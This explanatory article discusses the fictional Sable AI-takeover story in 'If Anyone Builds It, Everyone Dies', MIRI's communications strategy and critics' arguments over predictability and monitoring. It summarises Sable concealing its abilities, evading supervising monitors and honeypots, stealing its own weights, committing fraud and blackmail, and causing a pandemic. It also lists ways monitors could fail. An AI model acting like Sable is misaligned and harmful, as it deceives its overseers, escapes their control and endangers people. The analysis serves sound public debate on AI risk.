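# Why MIRI Put a Fictional AI Takeover Story in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

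## The book, the Sable story and MIRI's communications strategy

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a nonfiction book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence, by which they mean an AI that surpasses humans at almost every mental task. Little, Brown published it in the United States on September 16, 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. They argue mostly by explanation and analogy, but in the middle three chapters they tell a fictional story in which an AI named Sable takes over the world and humanity dies out.

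Yudkowsky and Soares both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a critical review of the book, Clara Collier recounts that his goal then was to build a superintelligence. He soon came to see the project as dangerous and shifted the organization's focus to the risks. Soares joined in 2014, became executive director the next year and is now president. According to MIRI (2025), the institute mainly did technical research until about 2022 on how to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe, which requires solving alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that people can live with. Since then it has mainly worked to warn people about the danger, and the book is part of that effort. In a mission update of January 2024, MIRI ranked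 policy and communications above research and called its communications "instrumental support for our policy objective".

### The three parts of the book

Part I presents the book's argument, starting with the claim that developers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the system will behave. Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, which may not be the ones its developers intended. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the book's analogy with evolution. Evolution favored ancestors who sought energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener with no energy in it. The book argues that an AI with similarly odd goals and more ability than its makers would take the resources humans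 live on, and that it could do so without malice, just as people can clear a forest without hating orangutans.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think this lets anyone predict the future in detail. They distinguish "hard calls", questions about the future that nobody can answer with confidence, from "easy calls", which people can. When a strong chess engine plays a human, which moves it will make is a hard call, but who will win is an easy one. They think the outcome of AI is also an easy call, even though the sequence of events leading to it is a hard one.

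Part II, "One Extinction Scenario" (chapters 7 to 9), tells the Sable story, a concrete, step-by-step account of how an AI takeover might happen. The book's web page *One Extinction Scenario* states that the story is not a prediction. Every chapter of the book also opens with a short parable, a habit that *The end is nigh*, a review in *The Spectator*, connects with Yudkowsky's past as a fan fiction writer. Unlike these brief illustrations, Part II follows a single course of events for three chapters.

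Part III covers the engineering problem, how the AI industry is handling it, and what the world would have to do. The authors propose an international treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. Collier reports that nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful AI processors of 2024 without international monitoring, while companies train their leading models on tens of thousands.

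The book's website hosts a large question-and-answer supplement, the online resources. In its opening page, *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wrote the book to stand alone and cover the whole core argument, while the supplement is for readers with a particular question or objection.

### What happens in the story

The story begins in the near future, when a fictional company called Galvanic finishes training Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes by the makers of a video retelling, quotes the book's passages on what is new about the model. Sable has a long-term memory like a person's and reasons mostly in strings of numbers rather than English. It also thinks better the more machines it runs on, which the book compares to "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn". Galvanic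 runs it for sixteen hours on 200,000 processors to attack a set of mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved when the book came out. The book estimates that a human would need at least fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts. That night, Sable forms plans of its own. It hides them and the extent of its abilities, and within days Galvanic releases it to corporate customers.

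SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* outlines the rest of the plot, which takes about three years. Sable steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching. Over the next months it gathers money, computing power and human helpers, and it sabotages rival AI developers. It then causes a pandemic of a mild infection that leads to cancer weeks later. Half a year after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population is dead, and the survivors depend on AIs related to Sable for treatment and increasingly on robots for labor. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself, and it rapidly becomes a superintelligence. It builds microscopic factories that copy themselves, and power plants spread until the oceans boil. The last humans die, probably by design but possibly as a side effect. Sable turns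 the Earth and the other solid planets into machinery and probes bound for other stars.

Sable becomes a superintelligence only near the end, after humanity has lost most of its power to resist. AI Frontiers therefore reads the story as suggesting that even an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" could beat humanity, because it can copy itself, work without rest and think faster. Collier sees in it the idea of fast takeoff, a rapid jump in AI ability from below the human level to far above it. The plot supports both readings, since Sable does most of the damage before the jump and completes its takeover afterward. Even at the start, though, Sable is more capable than an ordinary genius, since the authors write that it could have proved the Riemann hypothesis on its first night.

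### The strategy from which the book came

In May 2024, sixteen months before the book was published, MIRI set out its communications strategy in a post by its communications manager, Gretta Duleba. It aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, worldwide. MIRI wants humanity to build smarter-than-human AI one day, once it knows how to do so safely. In the meantime, Duleba also asked governments and AI companies for something she called less dramatic, to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt development if they later decide to.

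Because legislators work by compromise, she expected that a bill to keep humanity alive would be bargained down until it was too weak. She thought only lawmakers who grasped that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, "including their children", would pass strong enough laws. MIRI therefore needed more than general sympathy for AI safety. It had to convince people that a specific, unwelcome claim was literally true.

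Policymakers and their staff were MIRI's main audience. Duleba also hoped to reach the advisers they rely on, especially people with a background in national security. She included the general public because elected officials want to please voters. She planned introductory material for all of these groups. She also wanted to keep talking to deeply technical readers, partly because they make the best advocates and partly because only they could hold MIRI to a high standard.

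She wanted MIRI to be blunt, although several people had advised her to be more diplomatic. She wrote that many organizations already offered a watered-down message, and that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Her main reason was that the measures MIRI wanted were so drastic that only the full message would move anyone to adopt them. She accepted that MIRI's bluntness might lose it invitations in the short term.

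Duleba divided MIRI's planned output into "rock" and "wave" content. Rock content, such as a website or a book, stays useful for years, while wave content, such as a social media post or a talk-show appearance, responds to the news and is soon gone. A newcomer might hear of MIRI on a talk show, look it up, read the book, and then keep seeing its message by following its staff online. MIRI planned to start with rock content, and the projects under consideration included a new website, "a short, powerful book for general audiences", and a detailed online reference for the complexity the book would have to leave out. The published book and its online resources closely match this description. MIRI had probably already begun work on them, since *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) looks back on eighteen months of effort.

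The plan doesn't suggest that the book would include a story. Duleba calls it a "popular science book", and she wanted to hire writers who "know how to restrict themselves to valid arguments". She comes closest to narrative when she lists film, qualified by "possibly", among the channels MIRI might try.

One passage does bear on the Sable chapters. It explains why MIRI's communications team had decided not to build demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities. Such work did not suit the team's strengths, and others were already doing it. Duleba also argued that the capabilities that worried MIRI most cannot be demonstrated, and "by the time they can, it will be too late". A system that could really overpower humanity would do so during the demonstration. MIRI supported other groups' efforts to show milder or precursor abilities, but those are by definition not the ones it fears most.

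Part II may be MIRI's answer to this difficulty, since a story can depict what a demonstration cannot, but this is an inference. Duleba mentions neither Sable nor any scenario, and she does not suggest fiction as a substitute. One point in favor of the inference is that fiction suited MIRI, whose co-founder had written it for years. But a story is a weak substitute in one respect. A demonstration persuades because witnesses see what a real system does, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares decide what Sable does, so the story can be no more credible than the reasoning behind it.

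### Plain writing for a wide audience

MIRI found the plan hard to carry out. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Mitchell Howe reported that colleagues who agreed entirely about the danger disagreed considerably about how audiences think. The senior staff knew the many ways clever people go wrong with MIRI's arguments, while the newly hired writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to ordinary audiences. Each group doubted the other's approach. By the spring of 2024, Duleba had concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to finishing anything. The team tried rapid message testing, and Duleba held long conversations with people with varying knowledge of the subject. Howe also admitted to many false starts in trying to be approachable while keeping MIRI's "precise, no-nonsense honesty". He mentioned at least one large project, begun in 2024, that he could not yet discuss,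 which was very likely the book.

Howe, a former high school English teacher, described MIRI's rules for its writing in *Communications in Hard Mode*, a post from late 2024. MIRI's writers do not knowingly use weak arguments. They avoid unhelpful speculation, label their conjectures as such and say when they are uncertain. Howe worried that because readers seldom meet authors who work this way, they may suspect MIRI of trying to charm them or sell them something when it writes engagingly, and discount the content.

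These rules were not written for takeover stories, and they fit one awkwardly. A scenario is entirely conjecture. It is also more engaging than an argument, and Howe feared that engaging writing would put readers on guard. The rules do allow conjecture if it is labeled, and Yudkowsky and Soares label theirs, both on their website and in a short coda to Part II, where they present only the ending as a forecast.

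MIRI emphasized reach when it announced the book in May 2025. In *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book*, Rob Bensinger presented it as Yudkowsky and Soares's first mass-market book, meant for "the widest possible audience". He gave two immediate reasons why the AI race continues: too few people know of the danger, and some who do are afraid of looking silly. He proposed stating the situation plainly to as many people as possible. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (2025), Soares described a concise work of about 60,000 words that would bring the conversation into the mainstream. He promised readers who already knew his and Yudkowsky's views better statements of the old arguments and no great surprises.

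Soares explained the timing that summer in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He had noticed in private meetings in Washington that the message was getting through, and he told Yudkowsky that the time was right. He urged others who worried about AI to say what they believed without embarrassment, and offered the book's advance praise as evidence that this works. Of about seven national security professionals the authors approached, five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Soares conceded that the sample was filtered, since most elected officials and most people working in AI had declined to comment. The endorsements suggest that some influential readers will tolerate a blunt message, but they can't show whether the fictional chapters helped, because those readers were judging the whole book.

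Like Duleba and Howe, Bensinger and Soares never mention Sable in their posts or explain why a book that otherwise states its case plainly includes three chapters of fiction. The word "scenario" appears in MIRI's release-day post only in a quoted endorsement by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The publisher Penguin, which sells the book in Britain, does advertise "one possible extinction scenario" in its description.

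After publication, MIRI still did not mention Sable in its fundraising appeal of December 2025. MIRI reported there that the book had reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, that interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares had drawn millions of views, and that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. It named the possibility of rogue superintelligence and the phrase "grown, not crafted" as ideas that had entered public discussion. The online resources for Part II contain Yudkowsky and Soares's own reasons for including the story.

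## The argument that the outcome is predictable when the route is not

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their main defense of the Sable story by conceding that events are very unlikely to follow its exact path. On the web page for Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they deny that the story is a prediction and say that a longer book would have explored several scenarios. Each decision in a plot may seem plausible, they explain, but a few such decisions are enough to make the whole path very unlikely. They then argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, because "many paths lead to the same destination". If they are right, a critic who shows that Sable's plague would have failed has ruled out one path but barely weakened their forecast of the outcome.

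### Easy calls and hard calls

The authors prepare for this argument in the book's introduction with two everyday examples. Quirk quotes both in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a mixed review. Nobody knows how someone buying a lottery ticket will choose their numbers or which numbers will come up, but it is an easy call that the ticket will lose. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube dropped into hot water will be ten minutes later, but it is just as easy to predict that the cube will melt. The authors write of physics in general that "we know where almost all paths lead".

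Both examples rely on counting possibilities. Almost every possible draw makes a given ticket lose, and almost every arrangement of the molecules has no ice cube, so predicting the outcome doesn't require knowing which one will occur. The corresponding claim for AI is that almost every possible future after someone builds a superintelligence ends in extinction. But nobody has a list of those futures to count, as one can count lottery draws. Quirk thinks the distinction between easy and hard calls is a great starting point but objects that the comparison with physics suggests the certainty of a natural law. Yudkowsky and Soares do accept that easy calls can fail. In the last chapter, they recall Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

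### One route and many routes

A story can be improbable even when its ending is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the story probably won't happen even though each step is plausible.

Suppose an AI has twenty independent routes to power, each with only a 10% chance of working. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%.

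The weak point is the assumption that the routes are independent. They may all need the same premise, for example that the AI has goals people can't live with. If that premise is 50% likely, the total probability falls to about 44%, and adding more routes can never raise it above 50%. The total also falls quickly if something makes every route harder at once.

| Chance that each of 20 routes works | Chance that at least one works | The same, if all need a premise that is 50% likely |
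|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 44% |
| 5% | 64% | 32% |
| 2% | 33% | 17% |

Having many routes therefore protects the forecast against objections to any one of them, but not against objections to the assumptions they share. A failed takeover by one route could also make the others less likely to work, because it might alert people, who would then guard against them.

### Stockfish and the predictable winner

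The authors expect a superintelligence to pursue goals, unlike lottery balls or water molecules, so they return to the example of a human playing against a chess engine. In the online resources, under the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they use Stockfish 17, which is far stronger than any human. Its moves are hard to predict, they explain, because anyone who could predict them would play at least as well as Stockfish. They say that the smarter a real-world AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve whatever goal it pursues.

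In a footnote, they ask how someone who can't foresee the moves of a chess game can foresee its result, when everyone can know the rules completely and the result follows exactly from the moves. They answer that the rules determine a vast structure of possible games, which no player, not even Stockfish, can work out in full. A stronger player knows more truths about this structure than a weaker one. When Stockfish makes a surprising move, its opponent learns that the rules have a consequence they had missed, and should adjust their expectations about the result. The opponent's belief about who will win therefore contains more than their best guesses about the moves.

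Yudkowsky had worked out this idea in two blog posts on consecutive days in October 2008. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, he imagined a computer that plays chess by choosing each move at random, using the probabilities he would assign to the possible moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. He concluded that it would play worse than Kasparov, because it would sometimes make terrible moves that Kasparov never would. Sable's actions are likewise two humans' guesses about what a much abler mind would do, so by the same reasoning a real superintelligence would probably act differently and more effectively.

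One reader objected that an opponent who moves at random is just as unpredictable, yet one expects to beat that opponent. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* similarly concedes that an AI searching where humans have difficulty could surprise people while being less competent than they are. Yudkowsky distinguished the "creative unpredictability of intelligence" from the noise of a random number generator, in a line that Yampolskiy (2019) chose as an epigraph for *Unpredictability of AI*. The distinction is sound, but it means that one needs separate evidence that the opponent is stronger, not just unpredictable, before expecting to lose.

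The second post, *Belief in Intelligence*, describes what else one has to know. Yudkowsky imagines visiting an unfamiliar city, where a friend drives him to the airport. He can't predict any of the turns, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive. For that, he must believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city. He also expects Kasparov to beat a lesser grandmaster, even though he would guess the same moves for both players, because he knows Kasparov is trying to win and trusts his ability to do it.

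The example of the driver also helps answer an objection from chaos theory. AI Impacts, a research group, criticizes stories in which an AI's single remark to its jailer sets off a long chain of events ending in deadly nanofactories. No intelligence could predict such a chain, because small disturbances make its later links unpredictable. But a driver who finds a road closed can take another one, and an AI that adjusts its plan as it goes doesn't need to foresee everything at the start.

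In chess, the evidence of strength is plentiful, and the Elo rating system condenses it into one number per player. The standard formula for a player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half, is:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a chess parable, a vain amateur gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting master rated 2400. A young woman points out that he would need a rating of 2330 for that. Her figure is correct, since a 70-point gap gives an expected score of 0.40 under the Elo formula. The weaker player's chances fall quickly as the gap grows. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimates his own rating at about 1100 and that of Stockfish 14 at 3549, which gives him about one chance in 1.3 million. Even Magnus Carlsen, at 2853, would have an expected score below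 2%. Titotal warns that such estimates are crude when the gap is very large, but predicting the winner doesn't require a precise figure.

### The missing queen

Those odds are for a game with fixed rules and equal pieces. A conflict between humanity and a newly trained AI would start very unevenly, with humans in control of the armies, the power stations and the computers the AI runs on. To test how much a material advantage is worth, Titotal removed some of Stockfish 14's pieces and played against it at its maximum strength on the chess site Lichess.

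With Stockfish's queen removed, he won the first three games and lost only one of ten. He avoided blunders and traded pieces whenever he could. By the usual point values, he started with 39 points of material against 30. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, it would be 27 against 18, so his lead would grow from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with. When he removed two bishops instead, he won about half the games. Removing a rook helped much less, since rooks usually matter only late in the game. He lost about 20 games before he drew one, and needed about 30 more before he won. With only a knight removed, he lost every time.

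So the stronger player does not always win, and titotal concludes that some disadvantages are too great for any intelligence to overcome. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes the same argument about AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, using an estimate of how many rating points a queen is worth. A reader replied that the lesson depends on the game. In tic-tac-toe, a perfect player can't beat a careful child, but the smarter side's advantage grows as the game gets richer, from chess to go and presumably to the real world. But a richer world also gives the weaker side more options. The master in the chess parable says that one player can simply be better than another at chess because the game's possibilities "are not as wide as the Earth".

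Titotal suggests that the equivalent of the queen in a real conflict would be the combined militaries of the world and the AI's dependence on humans for electricity and servers, noting that it is "hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm". He admits that his games can't show how large the advantage would have to be. It would have to be much larger than having 30% more people, since generals have won battles while badly outnumbered, and secrecy, new technology and betrayal all favor the more intelligent side.

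The value of a handicap also depends on who receives it. Titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who thinks an extra knight is worth about a thousand rating points to an international master but perhaps fifty to an average eight-year-old. As a boy, titotal often lost to his father even when his father played without a queen. Whether humanity's resources would save it therefore depends partly on how well it would use them.

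In chapter 6, *We'd Lose*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to attack with "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible". They compare this to the Aztecs facing guns and to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. They think the AI's victory is very easy to predict, even though its exact angle of attack is hard to predict. On this view, an extra queen in a chess game against the AI would help humans little, because the AI would be using moves that humans don't know the rules allow. Malo Bourgon of MIRI argued similarly on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI as far above people as people are above ants could probably gain a decisive advantage through technology.

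Humans might also lose their material advantage before any open conflict. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humans and control more resources. Titotal's scenario requires people to discover the rogue AI early, whereas Sable stays hidden for months. One of his readers replied that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence.

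The comparison with the Aztecs overlooks that the Spanish arrived with guns other people had already invented and made, whereas an AI would have to develop its weapons while it still depended on human laboratories and factories. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts that this would be quick. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would rely on simulations, extract everything it could from existing data and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could greatly speed up research, but he still thinks self-replicating microscopic factories might be hard to invent, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than humans.

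Kraus considers it an open question whether a takeover would succeed, because intelligence is not the same as power. He reads the obstacles Sable overcomes as a list of possible defenses. Galvanic could have heeded the warning when its model began to think in a language nobody understood, and better security could have protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up the AI) and the biology laboratories. The authors can reply that each of these measures blocks only one route. But Kraus also suggests that cheap AI models could continuously read a more advanced system's memories and messages for signs of malice. This monitoring would affect almost every route. If it cut each route's chance of success from 10% to 2%, the overall chance in the table would fall from 88% to 33%.

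Kraus also thinks billions of other capable AIs might exist by the time a superintelligence does, and that they could help stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that people wouldn't know how to keep those AIs on their side, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another and exclude humans. Kraus answers that even imperfect alignment might prevent this.

The argument that the outcome is easy to predict is strongest when the AI is far more capable than everyone trying to stop it. It is weaker when the AI is only somewhat more capable, and for most of the story Sable is not yet a superintelligence. In those chapters, Sable is more like Stockfish playing without its queen than Stockfish with a full set of pieces.

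### Can anyone test the forecast?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that evidence could refute. They argue that a theory of how AI training goes wrong should also make predictions about today's weaker systems, and they call a theory that only makes predictions about superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for a demonstration with an unfriendly superintelligence. They compare Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology because it derives a final judgment from long chains of abstract reasoning about beings that don't exist.

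Yudkowsky had partly answered this charge in 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he wrote that the belief that Kasparov is the better player makes a "testable, falsifiable prediction" about the final position, even though it doesn't predict any particular move. The book's forecast is falsifiable in the same sense, since it would be false if a company built a superintelligence with present methods and humanity was still flourishing long afterward. But nobody could run this test safely, and if the forecast were true, nobody would survive to record the result. There is also no record for superintelligence like the many games that make people confident in Stockfish.

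Barnett and colleagues write that people rarely if ever catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, although millions use them every day. S.K., a forum user who answered their essay point by point, defends the book by arguing that no known AI could survive without humans or take over, so an AI would gain nothing by trying. This is a reasonable explanation, but it also means that the good behavior of weak AIs isn't evidence for or against the theory. S.K. makes a stronger point by citing odd behavior that nobody intended, such as the fixation on spirals in OpenAI's GPT-4o, because the theory predicts that training will produce drives that the developers didn't want. Barnett and colleagues, however, think that the examples in the online resources, such as blackmail and flattery, look human rather than alien.

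Barnett and colleagues also dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that engineers can only test their ideas before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, and that the ideas must then work on the first try. They expect a long period in which AIs can resist control in some situations but can't yet take over. They compare such AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. During that period, developers could find and fix problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

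S.K. answers with *AI 2027*, another scenario, in which a company improves its AIs step by step and still ends up with a dangerous one. That shows how iteration could fail, but a second story is weak evidence against critics who object to arguing from stories. Kraus reports a more direct reply from the book's online resources, where the authors argue that an AI weak enough to test safely operates under "a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, so a method that works on the first may fail on the second. Kraus asks why they expect such a sharp difference between the two.

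### What the AI would be trying to do

Stockfish's developers built it to win at chess. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he could predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knew Kasparov's goals. In the book, he and Soares call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict". So they can't forecast the outcome of AI in quite the way they forecast a chess match, because they don't know what the AI would aim for.

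They fill this gap with the kind of reasoning they used for the lottery. Whatever an AI ends up wanting, they think it is "vanishingly unlikely" to match what humans want, just as a given ticket is very unlikely to win. This argument works only if training does not favor goals that are good for people. Barnett and colleagues argue that it does. Evolution could shape the human brain only through the genome, which contains little information by comparison, whereas AI training adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They therefore expect the resulting goals to be much closer to what the developers intended. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, check its progress and change course.

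Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less sure that it would decide to. He thinks this hardly matters, because nobody should build one whether the probability is 10%, 50% or 90%. That is a strong argument for the policy Yudkowsky and Soares propose, but it no longer depends on extinction being easy to predict. The chess analogy shows that we can expect a much stronger player to reach its goal even if we can't foresee its moves. It doesn't show that an AI would be that much stronger, or that its goal would leave no room for people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for both claims in Part I, and the Sable story starts from them.

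## Why the authors wrote the story the way they did

In the online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares explain the main choices behind the Sable story. Some make Sable's task harder, so that its victory won't look like luck. They acknowledge that others make the story easier to write or believe.

### The setting and Sable's motives

The authors say they picked this setup because "it's plausible and easy to write." They set the story as early as they could, although they are unsure whether anything like it will happen soon. A later setting would have forced them to invent everything that happened in between, and each invention would have distracted readers and could have been wrong.

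They sketch three other openings. A breakthrough in memory, or in learning from less data, could produce AIs far more general than any before. Progress could instead stall for years, until researchers find a better algorithm long after people have declared the boom over. Or there could be no breakthrough. AI would spread slowly through the economy, people would patch its misbehavior as they found it, and on an ordinary day the AIs would become able to push humanity aside if they worked together.

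The authors say on the index page for Part II of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* resources that they wanted to show that an AI is liable to have "weird and unintended preferences". According to SuperSummary, Sable's training included games, deception challenges and hard problems, and it reinforced a tendency to seek knowledge and use resources efficiently. These tendencies sound fairly ordinary, and an employer might welcome them. But during its night of mathematics, Sable recognizes that it could accomplish more if it escaped. The tendencies become dangerous in the story because Sable can act on them better once humans no longer control it.

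### A careful company that still fails

Yudkowsky and Soares explain under *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* that they wanted to give Sable a challenge. If Galvanic had taken no precautions, readers might have thought that the AI won only because the authors were cynical about AI companies. Galvanic therefore has other AIs supervise Sable and sets honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave that test whether a model would take a real one. The authors think today's companies are less careful. They add that the most reckless company matters most, because a superintelligence still gets built if three companies decline to build one and a fourth goes ahead.

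*Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* gives three reasons. The first is realism. The authors expect real companies to blunder sooner, more often and more stupidly than Galvanic does, and they recall that people once said nobody would be foolish enough to connect a smart AI to the internet. The second is that a story about more careful humans would be harder to write, because they would hold out for longer and the AI that finally escaped would have to be smarter and live further in the future. Finally, the authors think that as long as nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, more care would only delay the escape.

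Yudkowsky and Soares call the carelessness of Galvanic, and of humanity at large, "one of the weakest points in the story", meaning a point where people could have stopped the takeover. Galvanic could have noticed that Sable was scheming, left the processors unconnected and waited years for a mature science of alignment. But it would have had to back off completely. They warn against trying one clever fix after another until the warning signs no longer appear, since the AI might then only be hiding its intentions better.

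In the story, a fairly careful company still fails, which lets the authors argue for their policy that nobody should build an AI like Sable. If Sable had won because of one bad security system, the lesson would be to build a better one. But this argument also makes their forecast depend on human decisions. Humanity loses if companies keep going, as the "if" in the book's title implies.

### One AI with many options

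Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the index page that they wrote about only one AI as smart as Sable "in part because it's realistic", but they don't think a single AI has to dominate. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a reply to Clara Collier's review, Max Harms, who works at MIRI, quotes a passage from the book where they say they could have written about "thousands of superhuman machine intelligences" that wait for the day when an attack would succeed. Harms also quotes the online resources, where they say it's hard to predict whether one AI will dominate.

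Because the story has only one AI, Yudkowsky and Soares didn't have to explain how thousands of different systems would come to trust each other, or why none of them would warn humanity. Copies of a single AI still raise this problem to some extent, and Collier asks why every copy of Sable stays loyal to the others throughout the takeover. Part of the answer is that on its first night, Sable arranges its mathematical work so that Galvanic's next round of training teaches later copies to coordinate and to hide their abilities.

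In their *Resources for Part II*, the authors say they present several options "where feasible" to show that the story ends badly whichever one happens. Sable steals a copy of itself with help from corporate spies, by exploiting software flaws, or by hiding the data in ordinary file transfers. It gets its first computing power through some mix of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted capacity, and it tries several ways into biology laboratories at once. The humans' actions also vary, and in a variant that Harms quotes, officials learn about the AI and are cautious for a while, but then foreign spies steal a copy and more reckless people run it.

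These options protect some parts of the plot better than others. A reader who doubts that Sable could get away with bank fraud can suppose that it used blackmail. But in every version, Sable has to get past Galvanic's monitors and then stay hidden for months. The book gives only one explanation for the monitors' failure, which is that Sable's thoughts change into a language they can't interpret. A commenter under Harms's post suggested two others. A training update could scramble the AI's reasoning so that the monitoring stopped working, without making the AI any smarter. Or Galvanic could relax its guardrails as a test, and Sable could behave well until the company made the change permanent. Alternatives like these would have helped the book most here, because so much of the later plot depends on the monitors failing.

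### What sounds plausible and what is probable

Sable takes about three years to go from escape to superintelligence. Under *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped from the overnight run straight to the superintelligence of chapter 9. They consider this entirely plausible and argue that history sometimes moves that fast, as when people woke on August 6, 1945, to news of an atomic bomb, or when ChatGPT appeared a year after experts had said AI would not master language soon. But they admit that in fiction such speed "would have made the scenario feel less plausible".

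To show that truth can be stranger than fiction, they imagine a headline announcing that Sable has launched a pornographic anime companion and won a Defense Department contract, while its most advanced version still identifies as Adolf Hitler. They say readers would not have believed it, but the headline was real, with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in place of Sable.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real future to be full of details that would confuse readers and strike them as absurd. They compare describing it to explaining social media and obesity to someone in 1925, when most people had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator. They conclude that their story is "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

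"Plausible" can mean believable or probable. A story is believable when its events follow from one another and resemble things the reader already knows, but it is probable only if the whole sequence is likely to happen. Yudkowsky and Soares say they aimed for both, but they couldn't always achieve both, and they chose how fast events move based on what readers would accept.

The Grok headline is a reason not to reject a sudden leap in AI just because it sounds like bad fiction. But it isn't evidence that a leap will come, since most events that sound absurd never happen. Sable's gradual rise may seem convincing, but that isn't a reason to think it more likely, because the authors shaped it to be convincing.

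The slow pace also helps their argument because if an AI that needs years and human helpers can win, one that becomes a superintelligence overnight presumably can too. The disadvantage is that people have three years to notice Sable, so a skeptic can question many small assumptions, whereas a fast story would have depended mostly on one large one.

The authors wrote the ending by a different rule. On the index page, they call the ending "our actual best guess according to what's physically possible", and it contains the strangest events in the story, including the boiling of the oceans. They accepted that it would lose them some readers. But physics only limits what a superintelligence could do, so they still have to argue that it would want to do these things.

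Collier pokes fun at the tiny, diamond-strong machines in the story's ending, which she calls a Yudkowsky classic. Harms points out that Sable builds them only after it controls the planet. A reader who thinks such machines are impossible therefore still has to address the takeover, although the story would then need another way for the last humans to die.

### Is the story slow or fast?

The authors describe Sable's rise as slow, but Collier objects that the story depends on a fast takeoff. She says the book mentions this idea in two sentences of the introduction and never defends it. In her view, AI has improved quickly but fairly predictably. Yudkowsky once expected AIs to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but she points out that they have spent plenty of time there.

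Collier cares about this because slightly different takeover stories lead to quite different policies. Strict international control of AI chips makes sense if the danger is a single superintelligence that no other system can monitor or counter. If AIs become dangerous gradually, people can study them, catch some of them misbehaving and improve their methods. She finds this gradual picture in *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters whose view she considers relatively extreme. In her reading, several competing AIs in the scenario become more capable and more power-seeking over years, and humans have many chances to act.

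Yudkowsky answered an early version of her review by saying that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Harms makes the same case at length, writing that the authors deliberately kept Sable from improving itself much until after humanity had lost control, to show that the danger doesn't require much self-improvement. His reading fits the plot, in which Sable tries to improve itself early on but discovers that it has its own alignment problem. More training would change its goals, and it doesn't yet understand itself well enough to make the improvements by hand.

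Harms also disputes the contrast with *AI 2027*, which extends the predictable trend and still arrives at an intelligence explosion (AIs rapidly building better AIs) that kills everyone. He thinks the competing AIs in that scenario matter mainly because the race between them makes the humans' position worse. In both stories, people have time to notice the warning signs but fail to stop.

In the comments under Harms's post, Collier conceded that she had chosen "the most extreme formulation" of her point and that it was inaccurate. She still thought the story needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between Sable and earlier AIs, since Sable gains the ability to defeat its safeguards in a single night. She argued that if Sable only does more of what current models do, then studying current models should help people contain it, but if it is something new, the authors need to explain why they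 expect such a jump.

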